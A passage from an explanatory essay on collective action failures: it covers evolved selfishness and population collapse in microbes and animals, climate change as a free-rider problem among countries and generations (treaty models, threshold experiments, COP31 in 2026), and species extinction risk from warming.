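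In the other route, the population's size swings wildly from one generation to the next, and the animals evolve to avoid crowded sites. More of them then breed successfully in good years, so the next generation is larger and more crowded, and the crash that follows is deeper. Eventually a crash leaves the population too small to recover. Parvinen and Brännström found both routes only under special conditions. In most versions of their model, evolution made the population steadier.

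Selfish behaviour can even prevent evolutionary suicide. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (Hin and de Roos, 2019) models a predator whose young compete for food with the species the adults eat. Selection makes one life stage better at feeding at the expense of the other, until the predator suddenly dies out. Its former prey then keeps the shared food too scarce for the predator to return. When the adults also eat their own species' young, selection can stop at a safer balance between the two stages.

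### Cheaters in a well-mixed tank

The mathematical case is clearest for bacteria in a chemostat, a tank into which fresh food flows while the same volume of liquid flows out. To persist, the bacteria must divide fast enough to replace the cells that wash away. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (Schuster, Foxall and colleagues, 2017) considers a food that bacteria can use only after an enzyme breaks it down. Cooperators release the enzyme into the liquid, where it benefits every cell, while cheaters release none. Biologists use these words to describe a behaviour's effect, without implying that bacteria have motives.

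Cheaters put everything they eat into growth, at a rate *F* that depends on how much digested food is available. Cooperators put only a share *q* into growth and spend the rest on the enzyme. If the outflow removes cells at a rate *D*, the two populations grow at these rates:

cheaters: *F* − *D*

cooperators: *qF* − *D*.

Suppose *q* is 0.8. Cooperators on their own hold steady when 0.8*F* equals *D*, so *F* is 1.25*D*. A cheater that appears then multiplies at a net rate of 0.25*D*. The cheaters would hold steady only if *F* fell to *D*, but the cooperators would then be shrinking at a rate of 0.2*D*. No level of food keeps both populations steady, and the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls as long as there is any digested food. Eventually the remaining cooperators make too little enzyme, the digested food runs out, and both kinds wash away.

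Schuster and colleagues proved that this happens however few cheaters are present at the start, even if the flow and the food supply vary. Without cheaters, the cooperators can survive indefinitely if they start with enough enzyme or digested food. The model therefore passes both the incentive test and the single-owner test. But it assumes that the liquid is perfectly mixed, that cooperators keep no extra share of the food they digest, and that the two kinds of cell are otherwise identical. Schuster and colleagues found surprisingly few reports of real microbes collapsing in this way, and none from a chemostat.

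### Experiments on bacteria and yeast

Most of the experimental evidence for extinction comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When they starve, tens of thousands of the bacteria gather into a mound called a fruiting body. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) explains that only a small minority become spores, which can survive until food returns, and that many of the others die. Some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group.

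In a 2003 experiment that Rankin and colleagues cite, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer took mixtures of a normal strain and a cheater through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. The result depended on the cheater. Some cheaters became common without much effect on population size, and others persisted after causing a severe crash. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the normal strain survived, while in others the whole population went extinct.

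A cheater can take over within a few rounds. If it starts at 1 per cent of the population and triples relative to the normal strain each round, it makes up 45 per cent after four rounds and 98.5 per cent after eight. The population must then survive on the few spores that the cheaters can make with almost no help from the normal strain. The experiment shows that cheating can destroy a population. However, because the researchers chose and added the cheaters, it does not show how often such cheaters arise and spread in soil.

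Strains that form spores well can also destroy one another. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, mixed nine natural strains in every possible pair. The strains came from distant places and would rarely have met in nature. In most pairs, each strain harmed the other and the total number of spores fell, in some cases to zero.

Yeast can withstand cheaters better, because a cooperating cell keeps a little of what it produces. To live on ordinary sugar, yeast releases an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars. The cell that made the enzyme captures about 1 per cent of these, and the rest drift away to other cells. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, mixed normal yeast with a strain that lacked the gene for the enzyme. Every day they diluted the cultures 667-fold with fresh sugar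 solution and let them grow again.

The cheaters grew faster when cells were crowded because they did not have to make the enzyme. As the population shrank, so little sugar was drifting about that the extra 1 per cent gave the cooperators the advantage. In dozens of cultures, the two strains approached a stable mixture in which only about 9 per cent of the cells were cooperators. The total population was about 3 per cent smaller than one without cheaters.

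The cheaters had nevertheless made the population fragile. Sanchez and Gore tested six cultures of each kind under harsher dilution:

| Change in the daily dilution | Cooperators only: cultures that survived | With cheaters: cultures that survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 times for one day | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| A sudden, lasting rise from 667 to 1,739 times | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| The same rise in two steps | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

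The mixed cultures could withstand a shock only about a fifth as large as the pure ones. Cultures that fell below a certain density died out even though selection had begun to favour cooperation again, because the share of cooperators rose too late for the population to recover. A biologist who saw only the last stage of such an extinction in the wild might blame it entirely on the shock.

Bacteria can also poison themselves. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) studied the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus*. The bacteria grew on glucose in a liquid with little buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity (LMU, *When toxins preserve populations*). They made the liquid so acidic that they died. The researchers found that denser populations were more likely to kill themselves because they changed the acidity more. Conditions that helped the bacteria grow could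 therefore wipe them out, while antibiotics that slowed their growth could save them.

Other microbes do the same. *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria* (2023) reports that a strain of *Bacillus* acidified its medium from pH 7.0 to 4.1, and almost all the cells died within two days. A second species kept the pH at about 7.9 and saved them. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* (2018) reports that *Pseudomonas veronii* instead makes its surroundings more alkaline, although it grows better in acid, and that it survived when the researchers added ten times as much buffer.

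Ratzke and Denk suggest in *Consumed to death* that selfishness may explain this behaviour, since each bacterium gains by eating as much as it can while all of them suffer from the acid. That is plausible, but the self-poisoning does not show it. A single strain poisoned itself without competition from a greedier one, so the case fails the single-owner test. The bacteria may instead have lacked something that usually protects them in soil, such as a neighbouring species that neutralizes the acid.

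### Relatives and small groups

If selection so often rewards selfishness, one might expect more populations to collapse. Relatedness is one of the main reasons they do not. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour a costly act if

*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the individual, *B* is the benefit to others, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is usually one half. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its siblings can have three more passes on more of its genes, because half of three is greater than one. The same calculation can favour restraint in using a shared resource. For identical cells *r* is 1, so each cell in effect bears the whole cost of the harm it does, as a single owner would.

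Relatedness tends to be high when only a few individuals found each new group. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand is a cheat. If ten cells found a new colony, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them is a cheat. With a thousand founders, the chance is 37 per cent. Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, tested this by restarting bacterial populations every four days from between a thousand and 100 million cells. Cheats became more common as the number of founders rose.

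A recent experiment on *Myxococcus* suggests that the number of founders is only part of the explanation. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) took bacteria through ten cycles of growth, starvation, spore formation and feeding on other bacteria. At the end of each cycle they carried over 1 per cent of the cells in four populations and 15 per cent in four others. They then studied one population from each group in detail.

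The bacteria from the 1 per cent treatment still made spores as well as their ancestors. The 15 per cent population contained both good and poor spore makers. When the two were mixed, the poor ones produced far more spores than they did alone, and the good ones produced fewer. The researchers traced much of this change to a mutation in a single gene. When they put the mutation into the ancestral strain, it made far fewer spores by itself but outcompeted the normal ancestor in mixed groups. These cheaters had evolved during the experiment and were coexisting with cooperators after ten cycles.

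But even the 1 per cent treatment carried over about 100,000 cells, too many for chance alone to exclude cheaters. If one cell in a thousand were a cheater, about 100 cheaters would get through every time. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the size of the bottleneck made no difference. The results depended on how much helping to make spores reduced a cell's fitness and how freely cells shared the substances they released. The tighter bottleneck also didn't protect every kind of cooperation. The bacteria from that treatment became worse at killing prey, and none of their spores tested had germinated after four hours, whereas all of those from the other treatment had.

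Staying near relatives can also protect cooperators, because they then share mainly with those relatives. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, found that a collapse caused by cheaters could rescue cooperation when the bacteria could not mix freely across space. A local extinction can therefore remove cheaters before they cause the whole population to collapse.

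### Policing and diminishing returns

Some animals prevent cheating by force. In many insect colonies, workers eat the eggs that other workers lay, which removes most of the advantage of laying them. Policing can create a new free-rider problem, because individuals can leave the punishing to others, but the problem is less serious here because eating an egg takes little effort. Bacteria can also evolve ways to suppress cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024) describes an experiment in which cooperating *Myxococcus* evolved this ability alongside cheaters, probably by releasing a harmful substance.

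The gains from selfishness may also shrink as individuals become more selfish. A bird that doubles an already huge territory cannot gather twice as much food, because it has limited time to fly around. Competition may also weaken as the population falls. Rankin and colleagues give the example of bacteria that make less of a poison used against rivals when few other cells are nearby. A trait that does its damage mainly in crowded populations is less likely to kill the last individuals.

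### Selection between groups and species

Biologists once commonly explained restraint as good for the group or the species. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food. George Williams and John Maynard Smith replied that restrained animals leave fewer offspring than their unrestrained neighbours. Restraint would therefore usually vanish from a group long before it could spread by helping the group survive. Most biologists accepted this objection.

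Selection between groups can still favour cooperators if groups differ enough and often break up and re-form. Suppose one group of 100 bacteria has 90 cooperators and another group of 100 has 10. Cheaters grow 10 per cent faster than cooperators in both. The first group has plenty of enzyme, so its cooperators triple, while those in the second only replace themselves.

| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after | Cheaters before | Cheaters after | Cooperators' share |
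| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 90 | 270 | 10 | 33 | Falls from 90% to 89% |
| Second group | 10 | 10 | 90 | 99 | Falls from 10% to 9% |
| Both together | 100 | 280 | 100 | 132 | Rises from 50% to 68% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population. If the groups never mixed, cheaters would eventually take over the first group too. Part of the remaining dispute is about terminology, because selection between groups and selection for helping relatives are often mathematically equivalent descriptions of the same process.

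Jablonski (2017) explains in *Approaches to Macroevolution* that selection between species is a different process, because the species themselves multiply or die out. This selection cannot save a species that is evolving towards extinction, but it can affect which kinds of species remain. In the model of fighting animals described earlier, a species on its own would settle at spending 9 per cent of its energy on fights, with a slightly smaller population. When Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues added a competing species that did not fight, the first species died out before reaching that level.

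They then simulated many species that could evolve, split and go extinct. When each species lived alone, extinctions roughly halved the typical incentive to be selfish among the survivors. Competition between species halved it again. This suggests that selfishness may more often weaken a species until a rival replaces it than kill the species directly. Real species, though, differ in many other ways that affect which one wins.

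### Little evidence from wild species

Rankin and colleagues list 27 results from earlier research on the tragedy of the commons in evolution. In 13 of them, something prevents the tragedy, and 12 are component tragedies. The other two are collapses, one found in experiments on microbes and the other predicted by theory for fish in which selection favours large males even though they are less fertile. This is weak evidence that evolved selfishness drives species in general to extinction, and even weaker evidence that it will do so to humans.

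Of the animals on the list, lizards come closest to collapse. Males that harass females can reduce the number of females and cause the population to decline, but Rankin and colleagues still class this as a component tragedy. The best-known candidate among extinct animals is the Irish elk, a giant deer with enormous antlers. Larger antlers may have won males more mates but weakened the species because they took so much energy to grow. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues call this explanation "far from certain".

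Jablonski mentions broader patterns that might involve evolutionary suicide, including large body size in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. Each trait may help individuals while making their species more likely to die out. But a higher extinction rate among large mammals would not show that selection for size caused their extinction. Large animals breed slowly and need a lot of space, so a change in climate or the arrival of hunters could have wiped them out regardless of why they became large.

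Evolutionary suicide would be hard to detect even if it were common. A collapse destroys the population that a biologist would need to study, and fossils rarely show which individuals left the most offspring. A population may also remain large until shortly before it goes extinct, as in the example of the fighting males. If a drought or a rival species then wipes it out, the drought or rival will look like the only cause. The shortage of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that evolutionary suicide is rare.

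Evidence from living species cannot settle the question either. Many have some protection against cheaters, and Rankin and colleagues suggest that collapses may have weeded out populations without it. If so, looking only at the survivors makes the usual outcome of selection seem better than it is. But this protection could also have evolved because it helped individuals or their relatives, so its presence does not prove that unprotected populations died out.

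## Is climate change a collective action failure?

Climate change is partly a collective action failure. Most countries would be better off if all of them cut their emissions more deeply, but each gains by leaving most of the cutting to others. This helps explain why the world as a whole does too little, but is less useful for explaining why one government does much more than another, or why a country changes course after an election. The explanation also leaves out many of the people who will suffer most, because they are not yet born.

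### The atmosphere as a shared resource

The atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases before warming becomes dangerous. This capacity is a common-pool resource, because each tonne one country emits leaves less room for the others and no country can keep the others out. Another five years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to UN Environment Programme figures in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. A country that produces a tenth of the world's emissions would be responsible for about 0.01°C of that. It gets the whole benefit of the fuel it burns but shares the damage with everyone else.

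Many fish cost more to catch as they become scarce, which gives them some protection from overfishing. The atmosphere lacks this protection, because a power station can burn coal about as cheaply in a hot world as in a cool one.

Suppose ten identical countries share the atmosphere, and a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage, $10 of it in each country. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing, but the cost rises steadily, to $10 a tonne once a country has cut 10 million tonnes a year and $100 a tonne once it has cut 100 million. A country that considers only itself stops at 10 million tonnes, because cutting the next tonne would cost more than the $10 of damage it avoids at home. If all ten countries do this, each avoids $1 billion of damage a year and spends $50 million. If all ten cut 100 million tonnes, each avoids $10 billion of damage and spends $5 billion, which leaves it about $4 billion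 a year better off than if every country considered only itself.

Governments sometimes do reason like this. In President Trump's first term, the United States counted only the damage inside its own borders when it valued cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide. The result was about a seventh of the global figure the previous administration had used, as the US Government Accountability Office reported in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020).

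Real countries differ in how much they emit and how much warming would harm them. Low-lying islands emit almost nothing and could lose much of their land, while a few cold countries might gain from mild warming. A country that bears a large share of the world's damage has more reason to act alone than the countries in the example.

### Why climate treaties tend to be small or weak

There is no world government to force countries to keep a climate treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members do better by staying in than by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models to find out what such treaties can achieve.

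To illustrate the first model with the ten countries above, suppose that treaty members cut emissions by the amount that is best for the members together, while outsiders still cut 10 million tonnes each. If there were three members, each tonne would do them $30 of damage in total, so each member would cut 30 million tonnes. If one left, the other two would each cut only 20 million.

| Treaty members | Total cut by all ten countries, million tonnes a year | Each member's net gain, $ billion a year | Its net gain if it left, $ billion a year |
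| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 160 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 220 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5.00 | 8.15 |

A treaty among all ten countries would greatly benefit every one of them, but any member could gain more than $3 billion a year by leaving. A treaty of four would also collapse. Members of a treaty of three have no reason to leave, but they achieve only about 12 per cent of what full cooperation would add to the ten countries' combined gains.

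In Barrett's second model, countries face the same choice repeatedly, as the ten herders did earlier, and can punish a country that cheats by emitting more themselves. But this also hurts the countries that do it, so they may prefer to forgive the cheat and start again, and a country that expects to be forgiven has little reason not to cheat. Barrett therefore allowed only punishments that the countries would not want to call off when the time came. Both models suggest, as Barrett concludes, that when many countries share the resource, treaties can improve little on what countries would do alone.

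Countries may still sign treaties. There are more than 140 on the environment, according to an old FAO chapter. But a treaty can attract many members if it requires little more than they would have done anyway. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each one set its own target and imposes no penalty for missing it.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that countries form a club whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and penalize countries outside the club by charging a tariff on imports from them. In his model, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable without penalties, but small trade penalties could sustain a large coalition.

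In the ten-country example, suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider $0.2 billion a year. A country that left a club of seven would gain $1.2 billion by cutting emissions less, but would lose the same amount in trade with the other six. The tariff is therefore just enough to keep seven members in the club. A tariff that cost outsiders $0.35 billion per member would keep all ten in. The calculation leaves out what tariffs cost the members and the chance that outsiders will retaliate.

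The Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, is a precedent for a climate club. But fossil fuels matter far more to most economies than those chemicals did, so a country would give up much more by joining. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. It recommended splitting the problem into linked agreements for individual gases.

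### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Fear of catastrophe could partly replace a penalty for emissions. If one country's extra emissions would push the climate past a disastrous tipping point, that country would suffer too. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld et al., 2008) tested this idea with groups of six players, each given €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it.

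A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep, on average, €4 if the chance of losing everything was 90 per cent, €20 if it was 50 per cent, and €36 if it was 10 per cent. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and several of the others came close. One of ten reached it at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. Keeping the money was sensible when the risk was 10 per cent, but at 90 per cent the members of a group that failed could expect to keep far less than if everyone had paid a fair share.

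These players could not talk to one another. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups of ten could propose a joint target and make non-binding pledges of individual contributions before they paid. Each player could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

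Each group of ten players needed 150 chips to avoid a catastrophe, and a fair share of 15 chips cost €6. If the other nine bought their share, a player who bought none would lose more than €15, so each player was better off contributing as long as the others did. Ports that inspect cargo for rats have the same incentive. With this threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, including all ten that knew only that their loss would be between €10 and €20. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than promised.

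Another 20 groups did not know the threshold, because a computerized wheel picked it from between 100 and 200 after they had paid. Once a group had bought 100 chips, each extra chip raised its chance of escape by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to each player, plus the usual €0.05. A €1 chip therefore returned only €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group, so each player's interest conflicted with the group's, as it did for the herders.

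None of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold reached it. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had at most a one in five chance. Players in these groups pledged almost 16 chips each on average but bought only about eight. They also proposed higher totals for the group than players who knew the threshold. They seem to have made ambitious proposals and pledges partly to persuade others to contribute.

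Uncertainty about the threshold does harm unless it is very small. In a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, none of the groups succeeded when the threshold could lie between 140 and 160, and four of ten did when it could lie between 145 and 155. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes these results and tests whether better information could help groups that start out uncertain. Groups of six had to reach a threshold between $0 and $240, and some groups learned halfway through that the range was narrower.

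| What groups knew after halfway | Average contribution | Chance of avoiding catastrophe at that average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold between $0 and $240 | $101 | 42% |
| Threshold between $84 and $156 | $109 | 35% |
| Threshold between $108 and $132 | $124 | 68% |

Only the most precise warning clearly raised contributions. Climate scientists cannot be nearly that precise. One estimate that Barrett and Dannenberg cite puts the danger point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air.

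Barrett and Dannenberg also apply their result to fisheries, since nobody knows a stock's exact minimum viable population. But students who choose for themselves are a poor model for governments, which must answer to voters and industries that disagree about whether to pay at all.

### Winners and losers within countries

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reject the usual account of climate change as a collective action failure in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They find little evidence that worries about free-riding have shaped climate policy. They argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether a treaty deals with free-riders. In their view, climate policy depends on the conflict inside each country between those who gain from a policy and those who lose.

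Suppose closing a country's coal mines would cost 50,000 workers and shareholders $40,000 each, a total of $2 billion. Fifty million other citizens would gain $60 each from cleaner air and a safer climate, a total of $3 billion. The country would gain from closing the mines even if no other country acted. But someone who stands to lose $40,000 will march, donate and vote on the issue, while few people will do so for $60, and this difference alone may keep the mines open.

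The citizens could run a $50 million campaign if each gave $1, but they face the same collective action problem as the people who wanted to save the bird on the hillside. A treaty between countries would not solve it, though subsidies for the miners might.

Both accounts predict that the world will cut emissions too slowly, so slow progress cannot decide between them. They differ more on other points.

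| Event | Governments wait for one another | Domestic groups decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large country abandons a treaty | Others cut less | Others change little |
| A new party wins power | Policy changes little, since the country's interests are the same | Policy may reverse |
| No treaty restrains free-riders | Countries do almost nothing | Countries with strong green interests act anyway |

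Some of the record fits the domestic account. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission limits. Other events fit the waiting account. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also limit developing countries' emissions. When Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, its environment minister said the treaty could not work without the United States and China. However, a government that wants to protect its oil industry may use other countries' inaction as an excuse.

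Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Comment* that Aklin and Mildenberger test the wrong predictions, because the theory of collective action does not require governments to copy one another or to do nothing without a treaty. The ten-country example supports them. Each country cuts 10 million tonnes without a treaty, and would still cut 10 million if another country stopped cutting. Each is nonetheless free-riding, because it ignores nine tenths of the damage it causes.

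This is a good defence, but it makes the theory harder to test. If free-riders need not react to one another, a researcher has to show that a government would have done more if it had counted damage abroad. The change in the American carbon value is one of the few cases where a government has quantified the difference. It also supports Aklin and Mildenberger's argument, because a change in the party in power caused it.

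Researchers have also tested whether voters want to wait for other countries to act. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Tingley and Tomz found little support in 26 countries for limiting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same, but considerable support for economic sanctions against polluters. In *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019), Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer reached a similar conclusion from experiments in the United States and China.

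However, *The social dilemma of climate policy* reports that in a survey of 604 people in Germany and the United States, even those who worried about climate change were reluctant to support policies at home if they believed that people in the other country did not support them. But people often assume that others think as they do, so opponents of a policy may have expected foreigners to oppose it too. The experiments are better evidence because the researchers controlled what people learned about other countries.

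### What happened in 2026

The United States joined the Paris Agreement under President Obama, left under President Trump, rejoined under President Biden, and left again under Trump in January 2026. In the same month, Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, the Paris Agreement's parent treaty. These decisions followed elections, as the domestic account predicts, rather than changes in the harm that the United States can expect from warming.

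If governments were mainly waiting for one another, losing the cooperation of an emitter as large as the United States should have weakened policies elsewhere, but there is no clear sign of this yet. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projects 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, down from 3.1°C in the 2024 edition, and the 2026 edition still projects 2.8°C. Part of the earlier fall came from changes in UNEP's methods, but Carbon Brief's *UNEP* notes that the 2025 report projected that lower emissions in other countries would outweigh the American reversals. One year is too short for a proper test, because power stations and car factories last for decades.

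Total emissions are still rising. They reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, compared with the 57.7 billion that UNEP had reported for 2024. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) quotes UNEP's statement that the chance to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot "has been lost". On the best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, which would require cutting emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035.

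Countries' pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent if carried out in full. That would leave emissions in 2035 at least 16 billion tonnes a year above the 1.5°C path, and 6 billion above a path that keeps warming below 2°C. A second UN report put the pledged cut at only 6 per cent, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century even if fully delivered, and existing policies fall short of the pledges. Players who did not know the threshold behaved in the same way, setting high joint targets, pledging less and paying still less.

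The annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November without its main political agreement. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the final draft, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The draft contained no clear commitment to reduce fossil fuel use or to increase climate finance, the money that helps poorer countries cut emissions and cope with warming. Delegates settled 36 other items, according to the organizers' count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, but many of these decisions were limited or procedural.

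Observers disagree about who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group of countries blocked any wording on fossil fuels and that a majority would not accept a text without such wording. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out and report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the draft despite its weak funding promises. Both accounts describe a dispute over who should pay and whose industries should shrink.

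Such a quarrel is not always a collective action failure, because some countries may be better off without an agreement. Suppose that one of the ten countries in the example exports oil, and that full cooperation would cost it $6 billion a year in lost sales. Its gain of about $4 billion from a safer climate would not make up for this, so it has good reason to block the deal even if it trusts the others completely. Together, the other nine would gain more than $36 billion. If each paid the exporter $0.25 billion, all ten would be better off, but the nine might still fail to agree on who pays.

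Since January 2026 the EU has applied a mild version of Nordhaus's penalty. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from making them. Nordhaus wanted a tariff on everything that non-members export, which would put much more pressure on them. Even this narrower charge led developing countries to complain in Antalya that the EU had acted unilaterally, which supports Barrett's warning about legitimacy.

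Free-riding and domestic conflict probably both matter. Domestic conflict better explains which countries act and when. Free-riding helps explain why even ambitious governments usually do much less than would be best for the world, and why rich countries find it so hard to agree on who should finance the poor ones. Some coalitions form outside the main talks. In Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to a global goal of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035. Because the goal is global, each country can still hope that the others will meet it.

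### Later generations cannot bargain

Carbon dioxide can warm the planet for centuries, so much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who cannot take part in any agreement. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006) that this makes climate change harder to solve than an ordinary tragedy of the commons.

Suppose that each generation can spend 1 on cutting emissions and thereby save the next generation 3. If every generation does so, each one after the first gains 2, but the first spends 1 and receives nothing. The second then faces the same choice, because its own spending helps only its children, whatever its parents did for it. Herders can promise to hold back if their neighbours do, and can punish a neighbour who cheats, but a later generation cannot offer its ancestors anything in return or punish them for their emissions.

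The first generation is better off emitting, so its choice is not a collective action failure, in which everyone loses. The choice is more like the landowner's decision to clear the bird's hillside. Even perfect cooperation among today's countries would not necessarily protect people living in 2200.

Generations do overlap, and most people care about their children and grandchildren, so the example is too bleak. The philosopher John Broome also suggests a way around the problem in *Climate Matters* (2012). People today could cut emissions and offset the cost by investing less in other things for their descendants. In the example, the first generation could borrow the 1 it spends. If the next generation repaid 2, including interest, it would still be 1 better off. Broome thinks it unfair for the victims of emissions to pay to stop them, but prefers this to leaving the damage unchecked. The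 plan would work only if governments used the borrowed money to cut emissions.

How much warming a single owner of the atmosphere would allow also depends on how much weight it gave to later generations. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (2024), Barrage and Nordhaus calculated the policy that best balances costs and benefits for the whole world. It allows between 2.5 and 3°C of warming by 2100, although it cuts emissions much faster than governments are doing. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues updated an earlier version of Barrage and Nordhaus's model and used experts' views on how to weigh future welfare. Under most of those views, the best policy kept warming to 2°C or less. Any estimate of how much warming rivalry between countries has caused therefore depends on an assumption about how much a united world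 would have allowed.

### Species as bystanders

Warming threatens even species that nobody is trying to catch. *Climate change extinctions* (Urban, 2024) combined 485 studies to estimate what share of species would be at risk of extinction at different levels of warming.

| Warming above pre-industrial temperatures | Species at risk of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| 1.3°C, roughly the level when Urban wrote | 1.6% |
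| 1.5°C | 1.8% |
| 2.0°C | 2.7% |
| 2.7°C | 5.0% |
| 4.3°C | 14.9% |
| 5.4°C | 29.7% |

Amphibians and species that live on mountains, on islands or in fresh water face the greatest danger. Most of the studies predict how much suitable habitat a species will lose, and a species may take a long time to die out after that loss, so 5 per cent of species will not necessarily have vanished by the time warming reaches 2.7°C. Some species may also adapt or move further than the models assume. For now, climate change is a minor threat compared with habitat destruction, as Hogue and Breon's figures show.

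The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, may have been the first mammal to die out because of human-caused climate change. It lived on a single low island in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. Seawater repeatedly flooded the island and killed most of the plants the animals ate. People last saw one in 2009, and searches in 2014 found none.

Hardin's argument applies only indirectly to a case like this. The shared resource is the atmosphere, and the melomys was harmed incidentally, like the unwanted second fish in the example fishery. The rodent's growing rarity did not make emissions less profitable. Nobody competed for the last melomys, and most of the people whose emissions raised the sea had never heard of it.

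An agreement among emitters would protect such species only as a side effect of protecting people. Existing policies lead to about 2.7°C of warming, which would put 5 per cent of species at risk, compared with 2.7 per cent at 2°C. If the best joint policy for the world's countries kept warming to 2°C, their failure to cooperate would explain nearly half of the risk. If Barrage and Nordhaus are right about the best policy, perfect cooperation would save far fewer species this century. Their calculation values damage mainly by what it costs people, and losing a rodent on an uninhabited island adds almost nothing to that cost.

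## How far extinct species are a guide to human choices

Writers who treat extinct species as a warning to humanity rely on three arguments. The first is that people have destroyed so many other species that they will eventually destroy what they themselves depend on. The second is that natural selection can favour traits that kill off a population, so evolved human nature could kill off humanity. The third is that people will do too little to protect humanity's survival, because everyone benefits from it but anyone who gives something up to make it more likely gets only a small part of the benefit.

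These arguments need different evidence, partly because those who make a destructive choice are not always those who die from it.

| Case | Who chooses | Who dies | Substitutes | Can they foresee, talk and enforce? | Can anyone learn from the failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide hunters and the bison | The hunters, and a government that sets no limit | The bison | Cattle and other work | They foresaw the loss, but nobody enforced a limit | Yes, later owners protected the survivors |
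| Bacteria overrun by cheats | Nobody | The bacteria | None in the culture | No | No |
| Islanders who clear their only forest | The islanders | Perhaps the islanders | Some, such as gardens | Yes, if they notice the loss in time | Yes, if some people survive |
| Governments or companies that risk human extinction | A few organizations | Everyone | None | Partly, but no world government can enforce a limit | Only from near misses |

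### People who outlived what they destroyed

The bison hunters survived the loss of the bison because they could find other work and their customers could use cattle leather. The first people on New Zealand's South Island lost a more important resource, the moa. They hunted these flightless birds, which weighed up to 500 pounds, and the larger species may have died out within 200 years, according to *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (Brander and Taylor, 1998). Researchers disagree about whether the human population then fell or only stopped growing, but the Māori, who also fished and farmed, survived.

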